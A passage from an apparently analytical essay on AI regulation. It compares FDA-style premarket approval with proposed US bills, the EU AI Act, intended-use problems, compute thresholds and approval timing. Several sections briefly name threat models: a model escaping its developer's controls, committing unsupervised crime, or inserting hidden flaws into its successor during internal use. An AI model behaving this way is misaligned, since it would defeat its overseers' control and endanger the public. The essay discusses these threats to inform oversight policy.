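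However, the framework licenses the company on condition that it has a testing programme, and does not say that each new model needs its own decision. Medicine treats licensing and product approval separately, so a licensed pharmacist still cannot sell a drug that the FDA has not approved. Under the framework, a licensed AI developer might be free to release model after model as long as its testing programme was in order. The one-page outline is too short to settle this, and the senators' next text moved away from licensing altogether.

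The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S.2938, in AGORA's copy, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, if the Secretary asked, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered model, even as a free download, without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Government testers would attack each model with methods at least as strong as those they expect in the real world and then give the developer a report on the risks they found.

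The bill requires developers to participate in testing and bans release until they do, but it does not create an approval requirement, because the test results do not affect the ban. The bill sets no passing mark and gives the Secretary no power to refuse a model. The Department of Energy might still be able to delay a release, because the bill neither defines "participate" nor sets a deadline for finishing a test. Officials could argue that a developer has not yet participated while testing is still going on, but that would give them no grounds for forbidding the release.

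The programme's stated purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors therefore put off the question of approval until there were test results to inform it. That order is defensible, but the government could learn that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to keep it off the market.

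### Approval before release

The remaining texts all provide some way to stop a model, and they differ most clearly when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a developer plans to release a model, and experts disagree about whether it would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Under an approval rule, this doubt counts against the developer, who cannot release the model until the regulator is satisfied. If the regulator can only block a release, the developer can go ahead unless an official can justify an order to stop it. If the regulator has to ask a judge, the developer can go ahead unless the government wins in court.

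The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of an approval rule among the seven. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. Independent verification organisations would assess the models, so the government would often be judging evidence that others produced, as the FDA does when it reviews a drug company's trials.

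An approval rule can still be weak if it has a deadline like the one in the 1938 drug law. If an AI licensing law gave the regulator 60 days and treated no response as approval, an understaffed agency would approve models by default. The MONITOR Act and its successors are worth checking for such a clause, because a single sentence could leave the regulator with only the power to block a model before the deadline.

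The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because the bill combines required testing with the power to block a release, it fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. Whether it also requires premarket approval depends on whether developers must wait for permission after testing is finished.

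Its sponsors describe the power more narrowly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs speaks of "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy comes closer to describing approval when she says that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, so until then the Act would work mainly as a power to block.

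Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. The Act goes further than any drug law in this respect, since the FDA has no comparable power to limit how quickly a drug company makes discoveries.

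### A power to block

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to register, which was the weaker option in Altman's written request of 2023. The rule resembles a licence because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, with nothing about safety, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a company whose models worry them.

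The other duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on its intended uses and risk assessments, before the release or at the same time.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an outside audit every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over that period must in addition hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate.

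*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, calls the draft a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill. That label also fits most of the Act, but one section gives the government real control. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend or restrict its release, development or use inside the company. The order can apply to everyone or only to certain users and uses. By default it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

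The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. After the order, the company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue beyond that, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

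Before a final order, a company can sue only on constitutional grounds. After that, a federal court in Washington can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to ten years in prison. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for about six weeks on a preliminary judgement, and for four and a half months before having to justify the order again.

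This is a strong power, and the Secretary could use it before a model comes out, but nothing guarantees that the Secretary will know enough in time. A developer can publish its report on the day of release, and an assessor's last scheduled report could be six months old. Large developers must send the department summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months, which might give some warning. An assessor that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer it. Under an approval rule, the company must apply before it can release a model, so the regulator learns about the release in advance.

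Other 2026 bills also start from the danger rather than an application. A July bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban is stricter than an approval requirement because a developer cannot lift it by producing good evidence.

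### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act defines adequate precaution for assessors. A company must reduce its model's dangers until the model's "anticipated benefits" "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or crime that the model commits without supervision, or the model's escape from control.

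Applied literally, the definition requires an expected-value calculation. Suppose an assessor thinks a model will bring $40 billion in benefits over a year, and that the worst realistic outcome is an engineered epidemic costing $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of the epidemic that year is below 1 in 250 ($40 billion ÷ $10 trillion). An assessor who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would pass the model, and one who puts it at 1 in 100 would fail it. No such epidemic has happened, so past cases can't show which assessor is right.

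The benefits are also hard to count because they are forecasts, and the company selling the model would probably supply most of the information behind them. An assessor would have to put deaths and dollars on one scale, as American agencies already do for road safety, and decide whether to count the value of the whole model or only its improvement on the previous one. The bill partly settles that question for risks by excluding publicly available weapons assistance and information available in similar form outside AI models. It does not exclude benefits that people could get elsewhere, which biases the comparison towards release.

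A more useful model may also be more dangerous and still pass. If the benefits in the example were $400 billion, the tolerable chance of the epidemic would rise from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25. Economists would consider this consistent, but many people would not accept a 4% chance of an epidemic because a product was very popular, especially if they did not use it themselves. The FDA also accepts greater risks for greater benefits, but usually when the same patients, who have a particular disease, bear the risks and get the benefits, and after trials have measured both. A general-purpose model has no such group of patients, and most of the people it endangers may never have chosen to use it.

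The calculation does not decide whether a company can release a model. If an assessor finds that the risks outweigh the benefits, it recommends changes, and the company must describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access or not filing reports, but not for falling short of the benchmark. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary must find that a catastrophic risk is "present or impending", and the bill does not require the Secretary to consider the model's benefits. A model that fails the assessor's test could therefore stay on the market if its dangers are not imminent. The Secretary could also suspend an extremely useful model if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

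### A power to ask a judge

The government's power to block a model under Anthropic's draft also depends on imminent danger, with thresholds similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and would either cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

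The bills differ mainly in the court's role. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A judge who found the government's position reasonable but would have decided differently should therefore refuse its request under Anthropic's draft, but let the Secretary's order stand under the FRONTIER Act.

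The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the judge would not be required to consider how leaving the model available would harm the public. The judge could still do so, since that harm would be the government's main argument, but a statute that lists only the harms of blocking a model gives the developer's lawyers an advantage in a close case.

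Requiring a court's permission is meant to stop officials from blocking a product to punish a company or favour its rival. Hashim, who is highly critical of the draft, sees it as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch has already targeted. The FRONTIER Act guards against the same abuse by making the Secretary's emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers can sue over any other attempt. This approach still lets the government act on the day it discovers a danger. Under a court requirement, a judge with no technical staff would need time to understand the case, and a ruling for the government would do little good if the model's weights were already public.

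Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had been advocating since June. After the leak, safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the wording that would override state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). It only suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, so the requirement to go to court may remain.

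### Conditions without a case-by-case decision

The European Union's AI Act sets demanding conditions that companies must meet before selling certain AI systems, but most of these systems do not need individual approval from an authority. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a system for one of these uses must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the law's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most listed uses, the provider does this itself. It then signs a declaration that the system complies, puts the CE mark on it and enters it in a public database. If the authorities later find that the declaration was wrong, they can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

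Some biometric systems, and the AI in products such as many medical devices, need a certificate from a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has designated for the task. The notified body can refuse the certificate, so this comes close to premarket approval, although a private firm paid by the applicant usually makes the decision.

The Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models and report on them. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine the model and require the developer to restrict or recall it, but the developer can release the model without the Commission's approval.

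American states have taken a similar path. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, while the three newest federal texts leave stronger state laws in place. A duty to publish a framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, and a state can fine a company that breaks them, but the company still writes the promises and decides when its model is ready.

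## Defining the product and its intended use

The FDA cannot judge whether a drug is safe and effective until it knows what the drug is for. One of the main objections to an "FDA for AI" is that a general-purpose model has no particular intended use, so the comparison with medicine fails on this point.

A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never thought of, so the regulator has no defined benefit to weigh against the risks and no defined group of people to test the model on. A trial of an asthma drug enrols people with asthma, but a chatbot's users may have no such trait in common. Without a label that states the intended use, the regulator also cannot tell approved use from off-label use.

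The missing label matters more for AI than it would for a drug. A patient who takes a drug off-label normally does so on the advice of a doctor, who is accountable to the profession and can be sued. A chatbot user can try a new use without consulting a professional. Carpenter and Ezell note that medicine relies on institutions such as professional oversight and malpractice liability to govern how people use approved products, and that their counterparts for AI are still at an early stage.

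### One model, three products

Imagine that three companies build products on the same model, with identical parameters.

| Offered as | Benefit to prove | Whom to test it with | A serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor for 12-year-olds | Pupils learn more than in ordinary lessons | School classes | Teaching a wrong method for months |
| Coding agent that writes and runs software | Working programs in less time | Programmers, on realistic systems | Deleting a customer database |
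| Symptom checker for the public | Sick people get care in time | Patients, and healthy people who are worried | Telling someone with a heart attack to rest |

A regulator could design a sound trial for any of these. It could test the tutor by having half of a group of classes use it for a term and then comparing exam results. It could test the symptom checker by comparing its advice with that of a panel of doctors on the same cases. But good exam results would not show whether advice about chest pain was sound.

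Testing a general chatbot on all its traffic at once could mislead reviewers about its risk in a particular use. Suppose a reviewer draws 1,000 conversations at random, 20 of them are about symptoms, and the model gives dangerous medical advice in 5% of such conversations. The reviewer would expect to find one dangerous answer about symptoms in the whole sample, a rate of 0.1%, which understates the risk to people who ask about symptoms.

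So the objection holds for a drug-style trial of the model itself, but not for trials of the three products. A regulator that still wants to require approval can approve each high-risk use, approve the model after checking it for a short list of dangerous capabilities, approve the developer and its procedures, or make the developer declare which uses it permits.

### Approving each high-risk use

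The regulator could review the symptom checker rather than the underlying model. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods transfer best to applications, where it is feasible to check that a product is safe and does its job. It thinks reviewing the underlying model may be intractable, because nobody can list in advance all the harms the model might cause. It suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide for these models. It would still require developers to document their base models, including the training data, because anyone evaluating an application needs that information.

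The FDA already works this way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, quotes the agency as saying it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless Congress has excluded that kind of function. One exclusion covers some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide what to do. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), reports that the FDA considers whether the software supports the professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A program that shows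 a doctor possible diagnoses with the guideline behind each one might qualify for the exclusion, but the symptom checker would not, because it advises patients.

The tutor and the coding agent are outside the FDA's authority, and a general chatbot probably is too if its maker does not offer it for any medical purpose. A person with chest pain could ask the chatbot and the symptom checker the same question and get the same answer from the same model, even though the FDA had reviewed only the symptom checker. The main weakness of approval by use is that it controls what companies offer and only indirectly affects what people do.

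According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative tools now spreading through health care may fall outside its device oversight. The agency does not explain which features would bring a tool under that oversight.

The agency also has little experience with such products. In 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to one narrow product, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, combined with a fixed protocol and a supervising clinician. The FDA could clear it because these limits removed most of the model's generality.

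### How the FDA might review generative devices

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not consider whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The paper is still useful for the wider debate because it shows an experienced approval agency working through the intended-use problem in detail.

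The FDA has traditionally tested software by running it on a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. The agency now says the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It also lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI devices.

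It suggests rating each function on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts. The lowest level is information that leaves the decision to the user, such as a heart-disease risk score. The next is advice that directs an action, such as telling a patient to go to hospital, followed by acting under a clinician's supervision and then acting alone. The second scale is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output.

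In the agency's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash rates low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care rates high, even though the software only provides information. Among programs that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat rates lower than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

Some details would make it harder for companies to avoid scrutiny through careful wording. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice any less directive. Reviewers would assess whole, realistic conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end up telling the user what to do. They would also count both too little caution and too much as errors, since a symptom checker that sends everyone to hospital does harm too.

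The two scales would work fairly well outside medicine. The maths tutor only gives information, and most of its errors are mild. A coding agent that changes a hospital's live systems without supervision would rate high on both scales. But the second scale only covers harm from incorrect outputs, so it leaves out the harm done when a model gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen.

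### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a testing approach inspired by how medicine evaluates doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. A company would first run the finished device through benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. The agency suggests ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, adjusting doses for a patient's weight and kidney function, expressing uncertainty, and performing equally well across accents and dialects.

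Another test is whether the device stays within its scope when a user tries to get it to do something else. A device that refuses too much also fails. The test partly addresses the lack of a clear line between approved and off-label use, since the product would have to decline off-label requests, whereas doctors make that decision for drugs.

The company would then confirm the results with clinical evidence. It could test the device on past patients' data, run it silently alongside real care, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge how it handled real cases, or carry out a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients who use it. Not every device would need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the company could compare the device's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician".

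An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because long experience shows that people who pass can also handle most of what the exam left out. The analogy with doctors is limited because nobody has a comparable record for language models, which may also fail where an examiner would not expect a human to. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for checks that device makers already perform. Lenz's more serious complaint is that the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a company should set the passing marks for a device whose outputs vary.

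The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby whose members include device makers and model developers, supported the two scales but objected to testing "competency". It wants the FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help, and to identify where the system is unreliable. This approach would stay closer to intended use than the FDA itself suggests. It would give patients clearer evidence about each task and spare companies from having to prove anything broader.

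The Chamber also asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might otherwise rate similar products differently. It warned that if a small change in a product's position on the grid brought a much heavier burden, companies would design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It opposed treating software as riskier just because patients use it, arguing that risk depends on whether someone qualified checks the output before anyone acts on it.

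The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Its policy, set out in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, which rejects one possible reading of the doctor analogy. The FDA has not proposed such a licence, and individual states license doctors in the US. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts nevertheless question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

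Health-care provider groups also pressed the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. But a device's maker often did not build the foundation model inside it. The FDA would evaluate the finished device and not the model alone, so a small company might have to vouch for a system whose training data it has never seen.

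As a remedy, the FDA suggests a master file, in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data and known failures in health care. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

Where evidence is still limited, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours this. Lenz notes that the agency's guidance already allows a similar trade-off for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it.

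### Approving the model against a list of dangers

Approval by use does little to prevent someone from getting a general model's help with a weapon, because nobody would apply for approval of that use. The regulator could instead test each model for prohibited capabilities, regardless of its intended use. Altman proposed similar pre-release tests to the Senate in 2023. These tests would not require a stated use or a group of patients, and one review would cover every product built on the model.

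The review would protect people only from dangers on the list. Carpenter and Ezell cite what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. Their example is the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A dangerous capability may also be useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Refusing approval keeps the model from both groups, but if the regulator approves it only for vetted defenders, the regulator is again approving uses.

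A model could also pass every test on the list and still be a useless tutor or a dangerous symptom checker, because the tests don't measure benefits or ordinary mistakes.

### Whether developers should have to prove a benefit

The AI Now Institute thinks that policymakers have focused too much on safety and should also make companies prove that their products work. Some harm is always possible, so a regulator has to decide whether the benefits outweigh it. The institute finds that clear evidence of the specific benefits is lacking. It wants companies to explain what problem a system addresses and how it helps, and it wants benefits to society to count as well as profit and growth.

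The institute also considers the evidence valuable in itself. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The institute thinks some AI products might not survive a requirement to produce such evidence, because nobody yet has a method for confirming what they are supposed to do, and researchers often fail to reproduce published machine-learning findings.

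This argument is most convincing where buyers cannot judge a product for themselves. Patients often recover without treatment, so someone who took a useless pill may believe it worked. A school that buys the maths tutor has a similar problem, because pupils would learn something over a term without it. A programmer can usually see within minutes whether the coding agent's program runs, so a trial of its usefulness would add less. The programmer may still miss hidden security flaws, however.

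Proof of benefit is also useful when one person buys a system and another bears the consequences. AI Now distinguishes between a system's users, who procure it, and its subjects, the people they use it on. An employer may be happy with a hiring program that saves money, even if it rejects good applicants. But none of this provides a way to measure the benefit of a general-purpose model as a whole, and a regulator that demanded such proof would probably receive sales figures and success stories.

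### Approving the developer or its declared uses

Regulators could avoid defining the product by approving the company instead. An inspector would check how a developer tests its models, controls access and handles reports of harm, and a company in good standing could release models without separate approval for each. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework may work this way. The FDA tried something similar between 2017 and 2022 in its Software Precertification pilot, with nine companies including Apple and Fitbit. The agency concluded in its final report that it could not implement the approach under its existing legal powers.

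An inspector who visited Massengill in 1937 could have discovered that it was not testing its elixir for toxicity. Thalidomide would have been harder to catch this way, because the applicant was an established drug company and Kelsey held the drug back over weak evidence for that particular product. A careful developer can likewise make a dangerous model, especially if the model can do things that the developer's earlier models could not. New companies would have no record to inspect. Approving the original developer also does little about people who download an open-weight model and modify it.

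If the developer had to declare permitted uses, the model would have something like a drug label. The developer might permit tutoring and coding but forbid medical advice. The regulator could then demand evidence for the permitted uses and penalise companies that sold the model for others, much as Tutt suggested for off-label use of algorithms.

But developers would have a reason to declare as little as possible. If permitting medical advice meant paying for a trial, a developer could avoid the cost by forbidding such advice in the terms of service while letting the model continue to answer questions about chest pain. The FDA's view of "talk to your doctor" suggests judging a product by what it does. The regulator could ignore a declaration unless the product kept to it, and testers could check this by trying to get the tutor to diagnose a rash.

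A narrow product could pass that test, but a general assistant could pass only by refusing most of what people now use it for. If the assistant were an open-weight model, anyone with a copy could try to train the refusals out.

Each option has different gaps, so a regulator could combine them, for example by checking the most capable models against a list of dangers and separately approving products such as the symptom checker. This would still miss unlisted dangers and undeclared uses. It would also divide responsibility between a developer that understands the model and a company that understands how it is used.

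### When a changed model is a new product

Under any of these options except approving the company, the regulator must specify exactly what it has approved. Carpenter and Ezell find no unit for AI as clear as a drug, which is the same molecule in every pharmacy. Without an agreed measure of how risky a system is, it is hard to write a rule for which systems need approval. Companies all along the chain from developer to user can also alter a model in ways that change its risks.

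The three products from the earlier example might involve three kinds of change:

- The tutoring company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The model's parameters stay the same.
- The symptom-checker company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of medical cases. This changes the parameters, and it can also weaken safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
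- The coding company adds tools, which let the model search files and run programs. Carpenter and Ezell call the software around a model "scaffolding". The parameters again stay the same, but the model can now do damage that it could previously only describe.

A rule triggered by changed parameters would apply to every minor fine-tune but not to added tools. If the symptom-checker company connected its product to a prescribing system, the product would move up the FDA's scale from directing actions to taking them, even though the model itself hadn't changed. A rule based on behaviour would be better in principle, but someone would have to test the altered system to know whether the rule applied.

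The FDA would review the finished device as the company configures it for real use, including the model, system prompt, safeguards and tools. This is sensible for a medical product with one maker, though the agency must still decide which later changes need new approval. It is much less practical for a general-purpose model, which thousands of companies may configure in different ways.

The choice of unit also affects what evidence a regulator can pool. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, the FDA can combine thousands of patients' experiences with a hip implant because the implants and the experiences are similar enough to compare. If 10,000 companies each run a slightly different version of a model, an accident with one version may reveal little about the rest. Conversely, a newly trained model could be so similar to an approved one that it arguably should not count as new.

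Researchers are working on models that resist harmful modification. If they succeed, approval of the original model could reasonably cover more of its modified versions. Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how much this will help.

### Defining models by training computation

S.2938 and the July FRONTIER Act avoid these questions by drawing the line at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training, or 100 trillion trillion. For most language models, a common approximation is:

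operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and the parameters counted are those the model uses to process each token. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations, which is just over the 10²⁶ threshold. This would take a little over three months on 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

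Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because small companies cannot afford to come near the threshold. It was also the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of general models to report to the government. But computation measures how much work went into a model and does not directly measure what the model can do. Carpenter and Ezell note that critics say American and European definitions of risky models cover both too much and too little.

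A compute threshold covers too much when a model that was expensive to train turns out to be mediocre or to have only harmless abilities. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that are well behind the frontier.

A threshold based on training computation misses small models that are dangerous. The 2023 order therefore set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations in three years, an eighth of the threshold. Tools and better instructions can also improve a model after training without adding to the operations counted.

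Fine-tuning is especially hard to regulate with a computation threshold. Further training of the one-trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.0006% of the threshold. If a law counted only the new computation, it would cover almost nobody who modified a model. If it also counted the original training, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a large open-weight model over a weekend would become the maker of a regulated frontier model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. This exempts the hobbyist, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's safeguards with a small fine-tune.

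These problems are less serious if the threshold only selects models for a closer look. A regulator has to test a model to learn its capabilities, but it can use training computation to decide which models to test first. The EU's lower threshold serves this purpose. A developer whose model crosses it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

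## Deciding when approval is needed and enforcing it

A computation threshold helps a regulator choose which models to examine, but not when. The FDA steps in before a drug's first human trial and again before sale. It can mostly ignore earlier stages because a molecule stored in a laboratory harms nobody. An AI model can do harm before it goes on sale, because a thief can copy its weights as soon as they exist and developers use their newest models to write code and do research before releasing them to customers. A regulator could therefore require approval at any of five points.

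| Approval needed before | Harms it could prevent | Harms it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Theft of a model that the developer cannot protect; accidents during training | None, but the regulator has only forecasts to judge |
| Use inside the company | Damage to the company's own systems; unsupervised work on the next model | Theft during training |
| Limited release | Misuse or leaks by the first customers | Theft, and harm from internal use |
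| General release | Misuse by the public; mistakes that affect millions of users | All of the above |
| A change to a released model | New dangers from further training or added tools | Harm that the existing version has already done |

A regulator that waits longer to decide on approval has better evidence but fewer chances to prevent harm. It has no model to test before training. It can test the finished model before general release, but refusing approval then won't stop anyone who has already stolen the model from using it.

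### A scheme with four gates

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is the most detailed plan for combining several of these vetoes. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying new aircraft designs, and gives the job to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. A developer would have to pass four gates:

1. **Compute report.** The developer tells the agency how much computation it plans to use. Projects below 10²⁶ operations usually need nothing more, though the agency can include a smaller model with an unusual design.
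2. **Training authorisation.** The developer describes the model, its training data and its timetable. It predicts what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions. It must also show that its safety measures and data centres are adequate for a model that capable.
3. **Certification plan.** During training, the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements for release and a test for each one. Final testing starts once the agency has accepted the list, the tests and the trained model.
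4. **Deployment approval.** The developer runs the tests, and the agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. If satisfied, it issues a "model deployment card" that sets out where and how the developer may use the model. Any other deployment is illegal.

After approval, the developer would retest the model periodically and report harmful incidents. The agency would carry out inspections and could suspend or revoke the approval.

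The checkpoint predictions are the most unusual part of the scheme. If a developer predicted that its half-trained model would solve 40 to 50% of a set of programming problems and it solved 70%, the developer would have to revise its later predictions. If the new predictions were much higher, it would have to tighten security, and the agency could pause training if it would not have authorised such a model. A developer that overestimated its model's performance would pay for security it did not need, so it has a reason to be accurate.

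This only works if abilities are predictable. Developers can estimate fairly well how a model's overall error will fall as they add computation, but Salvador concedes that such estimates may miss an ability that appears suddenly. The training gate is therefore a more reliable check on security than on abilities, since an inspector can judge whether a data centre could resist a foreign intelligence service without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do.

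Salvador suggests that an agency might start by requiring approval only before release, and add approval before training later, when models become more likely targets for theft. There is a good case for the opposite order, because theft is irreversible and a security inspection does not depend on the tests of model behaviour that researchers are still trying to make reliable.

### Use inside the company

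A requirement for approval before release does not cover a model that stays inside the company. Such a model might delete important data, leak secrets or introduce hidden flaws into the next model while helping to write its code. Outsiders would have little chance to notice, because there would be no customers to report problems. The SAFE AI Act would cover the stage before release, while the MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release.

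Under Salvador's scheme, internal use needs its own deployment card, with different requirements from public release. A model that only trusted employees use might face fewer tests for bias, for example. "Use" is hard to define because a developer has to run a model to test it. A workable rule might allow tests in an isolated environment but require approval before the model can change the company's live systems.

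A limited release, such as Anthropic's preview of Mythos in 2026, lets the developer learn from real users while it can still withdraw everyone's access. But the first customers are usually organisations that the developer has vetted, which are the least likely to misuse the model. A trial without incidents is therefore poor evidence about what criminals would do with the model, although it is good evidence about the model's mistakes.

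### Approving changes in advance

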